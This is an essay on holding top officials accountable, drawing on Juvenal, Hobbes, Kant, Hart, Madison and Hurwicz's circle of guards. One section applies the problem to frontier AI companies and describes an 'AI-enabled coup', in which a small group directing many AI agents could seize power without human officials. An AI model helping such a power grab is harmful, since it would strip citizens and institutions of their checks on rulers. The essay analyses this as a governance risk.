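# Who guards the guardians: holding to account those who have no superior, and control of advanced AI

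## The problem and the terms it needs

"Who guards the guardians?" is the usual name for a problem about enforcing law. Enforcement mostly works because somebody has power over the person who breaks the rule. If a police officer steals, another officer can arrest him. If the police chief steals, a minister can dismiss him and have him arrested. The chain ends with a person who commands the police, and it is not obvious who could arrest that person, or with what force. Political theorists have worked on the question for centuries, mostly with kings and presidents in mind. It now also applies to AI companies, because a small number of people direct the most capable AI systems.

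### Juvenal's joke and Glaucon's reply

The phrase "who guards the guardians" comes from a joke about adultery in the sixth Satire of Juvenal, a Roman satirist of the first and second centuries AD, though editors still dispute whether he wrote the lines or somebody added them later. Friends advise a husband to lock the door and keep his wife in, and the reply asks who will guard the guards. In the translation at Poetry in Translation, the guards earn a reward for their silence about the affair, and the wife plans ahead and "begins with them". The woman a guard watches can give him something he wants, and once he accepts it, he has something to hide too. A second guard, posted to watch the first, would be open to the same offer.

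The economist Leonid Hurwicz examined this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). If every enforcer needs another enforcer above, the chain never ends. This is the regress of guardians. Hurwicz remarked that an infinite number of guardians is not usually available, and that having one guardian watch several people may not help, because the capacity for guarding can run out. Still, observation suggested to him that people keep many rules tolerably well, so something other than an endless chain must explain this.

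In Plato's *Republic*, written some five hundred years before Juvenal, Glaucon says it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The guardians are the class that protects an imagined city, and Glaucon is agreeing with Socrates that a guardian is the last person who should get drunk and lose track of where he is. The remark is about drink, and it is Glaucon's, so it is weak evidence for a theory of government. But it fits the surrounding discussion of education, in which Socrates soon calls it disgraceful to lack justice oneself and have to depend on other people for it, who become one's "masters and judges". On this view, a city should bring up its guardians so well that they need no oversight. Hurwicz considered Plato the optimist and Juvenal the cynic. Lane (2023) disputes this reading of Plato in *Plato and the Idea of Political Office*, arguing that he took the abuse of power far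 more seriously than readers have generally recognised.

The weakness of education as a safeguard is that it provides no backup if it fails with a particular ruler. People then have to ask what could make that ruler comply.

### Coercion and accountability

Coercion is compelling someone to act by force or by a credible threat of a penalty. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, as when jailers lock a prisoner in, from coercion that works through the victim's choice, as when a robber demands your money or your life. Philosophers disagree about whether coercion has to be wrongful. Some hold that the robber coerces but that a police officer who lawfully orders a gunman to drop his weapon does not. Others count both as coercion, and their wider usage suits a discussion of law enforcement, where the question is usually whether a penalty will work and seldom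 whether it counts as coercion. Kiener also reports the philosopher Scott Anderson's proposal that one person coerces another by using a large difference in power to narrow the other's options. If that is right, the person who commands a state's army is hard to coerce, because that person already has the larger share of the power.

Persuasion, shame and habit restrain most rulers most of the time, but legal theorists have kept returning to coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* identifies a common concern running from Thomas Aquinas through Hobbes and Kant to the twentieth century: the ability to carry out a decision against someone who resists it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas called such people "bloody minded", and he took imprisonment as the model case because a cell holds the prisoner however hard he objects. A safeguard against rulers should meet the same standard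 and bind even those who do not respect rules.

Accountability is a broader idea. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his conduct to a "forum", such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as prison, a veto, a call for resignation or a ruined reputation. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition and require only reporting and debate. Bovens keeps them because without the possibility of a penalty the actor is only volunteering information. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, also treats sanctions as necessary for accountability. Publishing documents is therefore not enough on its own, though the documents may be useful to a forum that can act on them.

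In Bovens's account, someone other than the forum can impose the consequence. For example, an ombudsman can expose waste, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister. The forum also doesn't have to be the actor's superior, since a court can try an official who does not work for it. So a person with no superior, such as a ruler, can still be accountable to somebody, at least in principle.

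Kun's historical example is Magna Carta, the charter that English barons extracted from King John in 1215. Clause 61 provided for the barons to elect twenty-five of their number. Any four of the twenty-five could take a complaint to the king or his chief justice and demand redress, and the full group could enforce the charter "with all their might", which Kun reads as military force. No baron ranked above the king, but they could threaten him because they had soldiers. The arrangement also invited civil war, which broke out within months, after the pope had annulled the charter.

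### Who counts as a top official

A top official is a person or body, public or private, whom nobody in the same structure has the power to compel. A structure here is any set of posts with rules about who commands whom, such as a state, an army or a company. Immanuel Kant thought a perfect constitution was impossible because there is no power above the highest authority.

Often a superior exists but does nothing, which is a different problem, though easily confused with this one. A police chief may take a cut of the stolen money, or neglect to open the file. That is a serious failure, but somebody can replace the chief. Juvenal's household is a case of this sort, since the husband could dismiss the guards if he found out what they were doing.

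Immunity is a legal bar on prosecuting or suing an office-holder for some or all acts. It limits what courts may do but does not determine who holds power over whom. Foreign diplomats have wide immunity from local courts, yet the host government can send them home. A warlord may have no immunity and still not fear arrest, because nobody is able to serve the warrant.

The guardians problem, strictly speaking, arises when nobody has the power to compel the guardian. Appointing a more diligent superior can't solve it, because the guardian has no superior, and repealing an immunity does little unless somebody can then act on the repeal. Hurwicz's lecture offers a useful way to distinguish law from power. An institution's written rules define a set of legal moves, but people can also make illegal ones, and Hurwicz calls the game that includes both the "true game". Enforcement succeeds when illegal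 moves leave a player worse off than legal ones. A constitution sets out the legal game, but whether anyone can make a president obey it is a fact about the true game and can't be determined from the constitution's text alone.

### Four cases

Absolute monarchs fit the definition best. According to Aarhus University's history of the period, Denmark's King's Code of 1665 placed the king above all human laws, with God as his only judge, and confirmed his right to appoint and dismiss all officials, keep an army and levy taxes. Brunei is a present-day example. *Brunei Darussalam 1959 (rev. 2006)*, the text of its constitution published by the database Constitute, rules out any court proceedings against the sultan (article 84B) and judicial review (article 84C). It also lets him alone amend the constitution, after consulting a council whose advice he may ignore (article 85). The attorney general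 decides on most prosecutions independently, but serves at the sultan's pleasure. These monarchs have both immunity and no superior, which may be why people confuse the two. Repealing article 84B would change little while the sultan could still dismiss the attorney general. He would still have no superior within the state, only foreign governments outside it and subordinates who carry out his orders.

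It is harder to say whether an elected president who commands the army has a superior. The United States Constitution, in the National Constitution Center's *Article II*, makes the president commander in chief and lets him pardon federal offences, except in cases of impeachment, the procedure by which Congress can charge and remove him before his term ends. On paper he answers to voters, Congress and the courts. But the courts may lack the force to make him comply, because the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Department of Justice, which is part of the president's own branch of government. The ABA Journal's *Could courts run out of options if federal officials defy court orders?* describes how that branch could block a judge's attempts at enforcement. A judge could jail a defiant official, but the department could tell the marshals to stand aside. The judge could refer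 the case for criminal prosecution, but the president could have the prosecutor drop it. If the judge appointed a private lawyer to prosecute instead, the president could pardon the official after conviction.

This problem arises in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* records that in April 2025 a federal court found probable cause that the government had committed criminal contempt by wilfully disobeying its order. Some lawyers think the courts are stronger than they look. Contributors to Just Security, an online law journal, argue that the marshals cannot lawfully defy judges, because by statute they answer to the judges as well as to the attorney general. Noll (2025), in *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive*, adds that judges can use penalties short of jail, and deputies of their own. These arguments show that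 defiance would be illegal, would carry penalties, and would require more and more officials to join in. They cannot show what armed men would do if the president and a judge gave them opposite orders. A president is a top official to the extent that the armed men would follow him in such a conflict.

A supreme court has the last word on what the law means, and no higher court can overturn its judgments. But in *Federalist 78*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution, Alexander Hamilton wrote that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and depends on the executive even to make its judgments effective. Congress can also remove a judge by impeachment. So although the court is the final authority on questions of law, it is not a top official, because other people hold the means to compel.

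The last case is a private company. Shareholders normally elect the board, which hires and dismisses the chief executive. A founder who holds most of the votes can usually choose the directors, so the people with the formal power to dismiss him keep their seats only as long as he wants them there. Nobody inside the company can compel him, but the state can, through its courts, tax inspectors and police. He is therefore a top official in the company while remaining an ordinary subject of the state, for as long as the state is the stronger of the two.

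### AI companies and what they control

A frontier AI company builds the most capable AI models. Its engineers create a model by running a training process, rather than by writing it line by line. The process adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does well at the tasks the engineers set. The weights are stored in one or more files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model, make more copies, or train it further to change how it behaves. Control of the weights is therefore a large part of control over the AI.

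An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, sending messages or using a web browser, and that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. A model specification is the developer's written statement of how its model should behave and whose instructions it should follow when the developer, a business customer and an ordinary user give conflicting ones. This ranking resembles a chain of command. The specification also resembles Plato's remedy, because the developer tries to train good conduct into the model in advance. But the specification is only a document, and whoever controls the training can depart from it.

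Kun compares people who live with the decisions of AI systems to the barons before 1215, who had little means of questioning or punishing their king. Part of his concern is that AI gives power to too many developers and operators to hold to account. That may well be true of AI in general, but the guardians problem arises with the few who control the strongest systems.

They are few because training a leading model takes huge data centres and scarce expertise. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading companies also have more capable models that they have not released, while the best downloadable models trail by some months. These systems now work as agents, singly or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the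 code at the companies that build them. Whoever can direct many copies of such a system, whether a chief executive or a government that has taken it over, commands a workforce that needs few people. If that workforce could also do the jobs of the officials and soldiers on whom rulers have always depended, a small group might seize power illegitimately without their help, in what researchers call an AI-enabled coup.

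## The argument that a highest authority cannot be coerced

The kings of Denmark after 1665 had no superior because a written code placed them above all human laws. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had argued in 1651 that every state has somebody in that position, whatever its laws say. Immanuel Kant took much the same view in the 1780s and 1790s, but concluded from it that human beings could never build a perfectly just constitution. Most proposals for restraining rulers reject some step of their shared reasoning.

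### Hobbes's regress

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a civil war that he blamed partly on the common opinion that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared the powers of government. He thought a state needs a sovereign, meaning a person or an assembly whose decision settles every dispute, because people otherwise settle them by fighting. In chapter 29 he lists opinions that weaken a state, including the opinion that the sovereign must obey the laws he makes. If he must, then somebody has to judge whether he has broken them and punish him if he has. Whoever can do that has power over the sovereign, and so is the real sovereign. But the new sovereign must obey the laws too, so he needs a third to punish him, and so on without end.

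Hobbes makes the same point about limits. If someone can limit a king's power, that person is supreme and the king is not. People who find the sovereign too powerful can therefore restrain him only by submitting to an even greater power. Hobbes adds that a sovereign who can repeal any law that gets in his way was never bound by it.

Hobbes took the regress as proof that the chain of guardians ends with someone unaccountable, whereas Hurwicz looked for an alternative to a chain. Hobbes admitted that such a ruler could do harm, but thought civil war was worse.

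### Kant's master who needs a master

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant argued that history can be read as slow progress towards a just legal order. In the fifth of his numbered theses, he wrote that the greatest problem facing the human race is to achieve a society that administers law to everyone and combines the most freedom with "irresistible power". In the sixth, he explained why people will solve this problem last, if at all.

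Kant says there that a human being who lives among others "requires a master". Such a person is reasonable enough to want a law that limits everyone's freedom, but selfish impulses tempt him to exempt himself where he can. He therefore needs someone to break his will and force him to obey rules that apply to everyone. But this master must also be human, so he needs a master too. Electing a group instead of crowning a king does not help, because each member "will always abuse his freedom" if nobody above him can force him to obey the law. Kant concludes that a complete solution is impossible, since "nothing perfectly straight can be built" from wood as crooked as human beings.

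*The crooked timber of mankind* (2009), a chapter in a collection on Kant's essay, raises the question of why human crookedness should defeat a legal system designed to deal with it. Courts and police exist because people cannot be relied on to respect one another's rights out of moral conviction. Kant's sixth thesis contains an answer. The threat of punishment can correct the conduct of anyone who has a superior, but the highest authority has none and is as crooked as everyone else.

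### A ranking that would ascend infinitely

Nine years later, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant gave a second argument, which does not depend on anybody being selfish. Kant argued that every member of a state has a right to coerce every other member through the law, so even a prince's humblest servant has legal remedies against the prince. The only exception is the head of state, who cannot be coerced because all lawful coercion passes through him. If somebody could coerce him too, he would not be the head of state, and the ranking "would ascend infinitely". The head of state need not be one man. Kant says that in Venice the full council was sovereign, and each noble who sat in it, including the Doge, the city's chief magistrate, remained a subject.

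Kant concluded that the people have no right to resist even a tyrant. Gottfried Achenwall, whose textbook Kant used for his lectures, had held that a people may dethrone its ruler once continued injustice threatens the state more than an armed uprising would. Kant asked who would decide when that point had come. Neither the ruler nor the people may judge their own case, so there would have to be another head above the head of state. He applied this argument to Britain, where the leaders of the 1688 revolution had forced out James II. If a constitution gave the people a right to overthrow a king for breaking the settlement, they would need a second head of state to protect them against the first, and a third to decide which of the two was right. Kant thought this was why the British leaders claimed that James had abdicated.

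"Nobody can coerce the ruler" could mean that nobody has the right to, or that nobody is able to. Kant's 1793 argument supports only the claim about rights. He knew that people do coerce their rulers, since he lists Switzerland, the Netherlands and Great Britain as countries that won admired constitutions by revolution. On Kant's theory, nobody had the right to remove James II, but he still lost his throne. In Hurwicz's terms, Kant was describing the legal game, but everyone could still make illegal moves, so a ruler whom nobody may legally coerce can still have good reason to fear coercion.

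Kant did disagree with Hobbes about what rulers owe their subjects. Hobbes held that the head of state can do a citizen no injustice, a claim that Kant found "quite terrifying" in its general form. Kant thought that people have rights against their ruler which they can neither give up nor enforce. Their one safeguard is "freedom of the pen", the liberty to criticise the government in print. The citizen is to assume that the ruler means well and has acted unjustly through error or ignorance, so a published complaint gives him information he would want. The complaint cannot by itself restrain a ruler who deliberately breaks the law, though other people may learn from it that they share the grievance.

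### Deposing without punishing

Kant's *The Science of Right* (1797), which scholars usually call the Doctrine of Right, divides the state into three powers: a legislature that makes the laws, a governor who enforces them, and judges who apply them to particular cases. The governor is subject to the law, and the legislature may depose him or reform his administration, "but not punish him". Kant reasoned that punishment is itself an act of the executive, which holds the supreme right to compel, so punishing the governor would mean the executive was coercing itself, which he considered a contradiction. He thought the English saying that the king can do no wrong meant only that the king cannot be punished.

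Deposing the governor avoids the contradiction in legal theory, because it takes away his power to coerce without coercing him. But he may refuse to leave, and he commands the people who would have to remove him.

The contradiction also protects a governor only while he holds office. Once the legislature has deposed him he is a private person, and his successor could punish him without the executive power punishing itself. Kant nonetheless insists that nobody may call a dethroned monarch to account for how he ruled. This relies on a different idea, that the sovereign is the source of the laws, so whatever he did as sovereign counts outwardly as lawful. Kant was horrified by the formal executions of Charles I and Louis XVI, and thought them worse than assassination, because a trial implies that the people rule over their sovereign. This reasoning does not apply to a governor who enforced laws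 that somebody else had made, and once he has left office the argument from contradiction gives no reason against trying him either.

Kant comes close to repeating Hobbes when he argues that nobody stands over the legislature. He says no article of a constitution could allow one power in the state to resist or even restrict the supreme authority, because whoever restricts it must have "more, or at least equal, power" and would then be the supreme power himself. Kant concedes a good deal with the words "at least equal". A body with equal power might hold the supreme authority back without ranking above it, in which case neither would be supreme. Kant concludes that the restraining body would be supreme because he supposes that it could judge what is right "in every case", and could call on subjects to resist and protect them when they did. A body with authority over only some cases would not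 fit that description.

He also objected to relying on parliaments for a more practical reason. The deputies who are supposed to restrain a minister want posts in the army, navy and civil service for themselves and their families, and the minister influences who gets them. A constitution that appears to limit the government can therefore conceal a despotism. The guards in Juvenal's household were compromised in the same way, because the wife had something they wanted.

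Kant did, however, think that subjects may sometimes refuse their ruler, though they may never force him to do anything. Parliament may decline some of the executive's demands, which he calls negative resistance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy* takes this to mean chiefly that parliament may withhold money. Kant thought that if a parliament never refused anything, it would be a sure sign that its members had sold themselves. The encyclopedia also cites his remark that citizens must obey in whatever does not conflict with "inner morality", a phrase he did not explain.

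### The argument in four premises

Kant never set the argument out as a list, and the texts have different purposes. The essay of 1784 is about human nature and where history is heading, while the works of the 1790s are about legal right. If we put them together, the argument has four premises:

1. People with power exempt themselves from the law unless somebody coerces them.
2. Coercing a person takes a superior, somebody with power over him.
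3. The chain of superiors must end.
4. Every available master is human.

The chain ends, so every state has a person or body at the top with no superior. Nobody can coerce them, because coercion takes a superior. Whoever holds this position will be human, so premise 1 applies, and they will exempt themselves from the law when it suits them. No constitution can therefore guarantee that everyone under it obeys the law.

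The second and third premises are less secure than they look. A state has a limited number of people, so a chain of superiors cannot go on forever, but it could form a circle in which A has power over B, B over C, and C over A, with nobody at the top. To rule this out, Kant needs "superior" to mean somebody who ranks above another person in every respect. The obvious reply to premises 2 and 3 is therefore a set of offices that each hold some power over the others, just as the reply to premise 4 would be a master who is not human.

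The conclusion is also modest. Kant says that a *complete* solution is impossible, but according to *The crooked timber of mankind* he thought that people could still hope for an "approximation" to it. A constitution whose rulers rarely break the law, and lose office when they do, is not perfect, but the argument gives no reason to be indifferent between it and one whose rulers break the law every week. Nor does the argument imply that the person at the top will do much harm. Kant thought people should keep trying to limit their rulers, whereas Hobbes thought they should stop once they see that somebody must be unaccountable. To succeed, Kant thought, they would need a correct idea of a possible constitution, long experience, and a good will that is ready to accept it. He expected the three to come together very late, if ever, after many failures.

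Kant saw that the same difficulty arises among states. His seventh thesis says that no state can perfect its constitution until states have lawful relations with one another, and at present each state is like a person without a master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that his ideal was a republic of states with power to coerce its members, but that he would accept a league they could leave. A world republic would give national rulers a superior, but it would have its own highest authority. Premise 3 would then apply to that authority, and whoever held it would have no foreign power to fear.

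### A nation of devils

In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant seems to contradict all this by asking only for intelligence, not the good will he had asked for in 1784. He says that the problem of establishing a state is soluble "even for a nation of devils", provided that they can reason. He was replying to the many people who had said that a republic would need citizens who were angels. The devils all need general laws in order to survive, but each is secretly inclined to exempt himself from them. The task is to find a constitution under which their hostile intentions check one another, so that they behave in public as though they had none. This does not require anyone to become a better person. Kant even says that we should expect good morals to follow from a good constitution, not the other way round.

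Most interpreters think the passage claims less than it appears to. *Evil, yet righteous* (Bark, 2025) surveys several of them. Allen Wood reads Kant as saying that a just society must be able to protect people's rights by coercion even if its members have no virtue at all. Bernd Ludwig and Katrin Flikschuh hold that the passage concerns people's motives for obeying the law, which may be entirely selfish, and leaves open where the law gets its authority. Otfried Höffe pictures Kant's devils as prudent creatures who cooperate when it benefits them. Bark thinks Kant imagined devils who would rather enslave one another than found a state by sensible agreement, so coercive law has to organise them.

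If this is right, the devils are subjects, and Kant is claiming in the passage that force can make thoroughly selfish subjects behave. He had already said this in 1784, but he also found a difficulty then with whoever applies the force. The devils passage does not remove that difficulty.

William Clohesy, another interpreter, says that devils cannot solve the problem themselves, though it can be solved for them. As Bark reports in an earlier article, Clohesy thinks a wise and "extraordinarily patient lawgiver" would have to provide their constitution. This makes the two texts consistent, but it raises the question Kant asked in 1784 of where the lawgiver is to come from, since a lawgiver who is a devil will exempt himself too.

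Bark objects that Clohesy's devils would break the law whenever they had the slightest chance of getting away with it, and that one violation would soon lead to others. To stop them, the lawgiver would need to be about as knowing and powerful as God. The objection is strongest for the highest office, since its holder is more likely than anyone else in the state to escape punishment.

On the narrower reading of the passage, which seems better on balance, devils could live under a just constitution, but somebody who is not a devil would have to introduce and maintain it. A broader reading is possible, because Kant speaks of turning the state's inner forces against one another, and by a republic he means a state that separates the executive from the legislature. He may have come to think that devils in different offices could hold one another in check with no master above them, which would amount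 to giving up premise 2 or 3. But he does not say how devils in office would keep to their separate powers, and elsewhere in the essay he is as suspicious of rulers as ever. He does not want philosophers to become kings, because holding power "inevitably corrupts the free judgments of reason". He concedes that a person who has got hold of power will not let the people prescribe laws to him. He relies for improvement on a "moral politician", who corrects faults in the constitution even against his own interests.

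### Do powerful people obey only when coerced?

The 1784 version of the first premise, that an unsupervised ruler will *always* abuse his freedom, is too strong even for Kant's purposes. If it were true, there would be no moral politicians, and it would be pointless to hope that people with power might show a good will.

Kant could also rely on a weaker claim. He quotes a Latin maxim that we may presume everyone bad until they give us security that they are not. This means that people who live side by side are a potential threat to one another whatever they intend, and that nobody has to wait for an injury before asking for protection. As Bark points out, this falls well short of calling human beings evil.

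Kant's later case for having a state does not assume that people are selfish either. Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, stresses that it holds "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". Suppose two decent neighbours disagree in good faith about where the boundary between their fields runs. Neither has the authority to settle the matter for the other, so each would be imposing a private judgement if he tried. They need an institution that can decide for both. Even a society of good people therefore needs somebody with the last word, and premise 1 matters only when we ask whether that somebody will misuse this authority.

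H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, gave the best-known reason to think that officials often obey without coercion. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued against earlier theorists who had described law as orders backed by threats. He thought this description might fit a thief's relation to the police, but not a judge's relation to the rules that determine which statutes are valid. A judge who applies the statute in force, even though she preferred the one it replaced, is usually not acting out of fear. She treats the rules as standards for her own work and criticises colleagues who depart from them. Hart thought a legal system could exist even if ordinary citizens obeyed purely out of fear, so long as its officials accepted its basic rules in this way. This is nearly the reverse of Kant's picture, because for Hart the system depends most on willing acceptance by officials, who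 have the least to fear from it.

Hart's view offers limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, he allows that officials may accept the rules out of habit, to fit in, or because it serves their long-term interests, and not only for moral reasons. That makes it easier to believe that they accept them, but an official who goes along out of interest may stop when his interests change. Second, Hart was explaining what it is for a legal system to exist, not how to predict whether a particular president will obey a statute he dislikes. If enough officials stopped accepting the rules, he would say that the system had broken down.

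Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, took up that factual question in *The Force of Law* (2015). Officials often do what the law requires because they wanted to do it anyway, or because they fear losing a lawsuit or an election. To learn whether they obey the law because it is the law, we have to look at cases where it required something they thought unwise and they faced no penalty for disobeying. Schauer doubted that American officials give the law much weight in those cases. In his view, voters and the press punish officials for policies that turn out badly, but seldom for illegality itself when they like the policy.

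Such cases are hard to interpret. American law generally requires a president to end hostilities within sixty days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 President Obama continued the air campaign in Libya past that limit without approval, and neither Congress nor the courts penalised him. This looks like support for Schauer, but the administration also argued at length that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities", and it is unclear why it would have done so if the law carried no weight. A defender of Schauer could answer that the administration was trying to avoid political trouble, so the episode does not settle whether Schauer is right.

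Hart and Schauer only partly disagree. Most officials can accept the rules on most days, as Hart says, and some can still abandon them when the stakes are high and nobody can stop them, as Schauer fears. The second possibility is enough for Kant's conclusion. If some rulers will exempt themselves, and nobody can tell in advance which ones, then a constitution that leaves its highest office unrestrained cannot guarantee obedience to law. A better record among rulers would make violations less frequent but would not provide that guarantee. How much the record should reassure us depends on how much damage one bad ruler could do and whether we could recover from it.

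### Dividing the last word

Another reply to Hobbes's regress does not depend on the character of rulers. Hobbes assumed that limiting a sovereign means giving him orders and punishing him when he disobeys. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* that limits often work instead by making certain acts legally invalid. The American Constitution, for example, forbids Congress to establish a national church. If Congress passed a statute establishing one, there would be no higher legislature to punish it, but the statute would be invalid and judges would decline to apply it. The limit is part of the rules about what counts as a law. Those rules exist because officials in general follow them, so nobody above Congress has to issue them as commands.

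Hobbes would say that if judges decide whether the statute is valid, then the judges are sovereign. But judges who have the last word on what the Constitution means do not have the last word on taxes or pardons, and Congress and the states can together amend the text that the judges interpret. Hobbes reasons that because every dispute needs somebody to settle it, a single person or body must settle all disputes, which does not follow. Every football match needs a referee whose decision is final, but no single person referees every match.

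The reply also counts against Kant's claim that whoever restricts the supreme power must be supreme himself, because that claim assumed that the restraining body could judge every case. Both men have a fair point about disputes over where the boundaries lie. When two offices disagree about which of them has the last word, there may be nobody with authority to decide. In 1642 a quarrel of roughly this kind, between Charles I and Parliament over who controlled the militia, ended in war. Other states with divided authority have lived with such quarrels for generations without fighting. The risk of deadlock has to be weighed against the danger of a ruler whom nobody may lawfully restrain.

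The reply shows only that *legal* authority can be divided. Hobbes also thought that agreements not backed by force are only words, and a judge's ruling that a statute is invalid does not stop soldiers who are willing to enforce it. A full answer to him would require several offices with some real means of hurting or obstructing one another, and a reason to use it.

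## Offices that check one another

Kant's third premise, that the chain of superiors must end, has persuaded people who agree with him on little else. The economist James Buchanan, in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), wrote that "the enforcement hierarchy must stop somewhere", and thought nobody had found a fully satisfactory way to restrain the state at the end of it. The main alternative to a chain that ends is a circle of mutual checks, in which several offices can each obstruct or penalise the others and none ranks above the rest.

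### Montesquieu's three powers

The idea of balancing rulers against one another is ancient. Levy, in *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies* (2022), credits Aristotle with establishing the view that a mixture of rule by one person, by the few and by the many might be the most lawful and moderate government. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French magistrate Montesquieu divided government mainly by the kind of work it does: making laws, carrying them out, and judging disputes and crimes. Someone who both makes and carries out the laws can make tyrannical laws and carry them out tyrannically. A judge who also makes the law can decide cases as he likes, and one who also commands the police can become an oppressor. Montesquieu concluded that power has to check power because he thought anyone who has it will abuse it until he meets a limit, which is close to Kant's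 first premise.

Separating the work of government does some good by itself. *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (Waldron, 2013) explains that a government that respects the separation cannot simply decide to act against a particular person. It has to pass a law and apply it to the case before it acts, and somebody may object at each stage. But separation alone gives a judge whose job is to hold hearings no way to stop an executive that skips them.

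Montesquieu therefore wanted the powers to overlap. In his account of England, the king could reject bills, while parliament voted taxes each year, could disband the army, and could punish ministers for how they had carried out the laws, though it could not try the king. He saw that such powers might bring one another to a standstill, but expected events to force them to act together.

### Madison's means and motives

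Opponents of the proposed American constitution complained that it mixed the powers Montesquieu had separated, for example by letting the president veto bills. James Madison, one of its main designers, replied in *Federalist No. 47* (1788) that Montesquieu had objected only to the same people holding the whole of two powers. Madison went on to argue that partial overlaps were necessary.

In *Federalist 48* (1788), Madison argued that experience in the states had shown it was not enough to mark the boundaries of each office precisely and trust to "these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". Pennsylvania's Council of Censors, elected in 1783 to find out whether anyone had violated the state's constitution, reported that the legislature had altered judges' salaries and decided cases that belonged to the courts. The written rules were clear enough, but nobody had been able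 to make the legislature follow them.

Madison's remedy, in *Federalist 51* (1788), was to give the people who run each department "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives, to resist encroachments of the others". The means are powers such as the veto and control of money, and the motive is ambition. A senator who wants to be powerful needs the Senate to be powerful, so he has a selfish reason to object when a president starts making law by decree. Madison added that presidents and judges who depended on the legislature for their pay would be independent in name only. The Constitution forbids Congress to cut a judge's salary or to change a president's during his term. It also bars members of Congress from holding other federal posts while they sit. This only partly meets Kant's complaint about deputies who hope for jobs from the minister they are supposed to restrain, because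 members can still hope for a job after they leave Congress.

Madison did not expect rivalry between offices to be enough. In the same essay, he calls dependence on the people the "primary controul" on government and the rest "auxiliary precautions". He describes using rivalry as supplying "by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives". Seven years later, Kant wanted roughly the same method for his nation of devils.

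### One law and the people who had to obey it

A 1970s dispute over sewage treatment shows how the American checks work in sequence. In October 1972 Congress passed a bill that provided $18 billion over three years for treatment plants. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or return it, and Richard Nixon returned this one. A veto works without force, but only if officials treat the returned bill as having no legal effect.

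Congress can override a veto only if two-thirds of those voting in each house agree. The law professor Sanford Levinson, quoted in Nyhan's *Sanford Levinson's case against the veto*, has complained that one president can negate the views of up to 289 members of the House and 66 senators. In 1972 Congress overrode Nixon's veto within a day, by 52 to 12 in the Senate and 247 to 23 in the House, with the help of many of his fellow Republicans. The bill became law, but Nixon was still responsible for carrying it out. He told the head of the Environmental Protection Agency to release less than half of the money for the first two years. The agency's head complied, and Congress had nobody of its own to release the rest.

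New York City sued. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not allow the agency to hold the money back, and the administration, by then Gerald Ford's, released it. The Court could not have paid out the money itself, so it relied on Ford's officials to accept the ruling.

Congress can also refuse money. The Constitution allows no payment from the Treasury without an appropriation, and it limits appropriations for the army to two years. A refusal is harder to defy than an order because it doesn't require anyone to act, but it works only if Treasury officials turn down a president who demands payment anyway and the president has no other source of funds. In the 1980s Congress barred spending on the Contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. Members of President Reagan's staff used gifts from foreign governments and the proceeds of secret arms sales to Iran to keep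 them supplied. The White House was already finding ways around Congress's control of money when a federal appeals court turned away members of Congress who had sued over the administration's support for the Contras. Devins (2009) quotes Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, who reasoned that Congress had "formidable weapons" in its control of money and its power to investigate.

In all these episodes, an office could block something more easily than it could get something done. This is somewhat reassuring, because a president who wants to seize power has to get many things done. But every block depended on subordinates who treated it as binding.

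### Hurwicz's three guards

Hurwicz's Nobel lecture restates the problem in terms of game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the president, Congress and the courts each do best by keeping to their constitutional roles as long as the others do, some economists would call the constitution self-enforcing. Hurwicz disagreed, because the claim assumes that players consider only legal moves and that some machinery reliably produces the outcomes the rules prescribe.

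Suppose a president values obeying a court ruling at 3 and his best lawful alternative, asking Congress to change the law, at 2. Obeying is then his best lawful option. But if he values ignoring the ruling at 5, he will ignore it unless he expects a penalty greater than 2. The people who would impose that penalty must also find it worthwhile to do so.

One standard for enforcement is that every illegal move must be worse for the player than some legal one, whatever the others do. Hurwicz thought this was too strict, because a normally law-abiding person may lose by staying honest when everyone else cheats. Under a weaker standard, whether officials obey the same set of rules can depend on whether they expect one another to obey.

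Hurwicz then offered his circle of three guards, in which each guard is watched by another. Guard 1 watches both a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. He said that the circle works if watching someone makes him honest. That is a large assumption, and any two of the guards can defeat the circle by colluding.

If three guards watch one another in a circle, any two can conspire to rob the treasure, because one of them has power over the only person who could stop them. Suppose guard 1 steals from the treasure and gives guard 2 a share to keep quiet. Guard 3 ought to punish guard 2, but guard 1 watches guard 3 and can threaten to punish him on a false charge. If guards 1 and 3 share the loot, guard 2 ought to punish guard 1, but guard 3 has power over guard 2. If guards 2 and 3 conspire, guard 2 can force guard 1 to hand over the treasure while guard 3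 looks away, and guard 1 cannot safely punish guard 3 while guard 2 is threatening him. A longer circle is somewhat safer, because the threat has to reach an honest guard through other people, who may refuse to pass it on.

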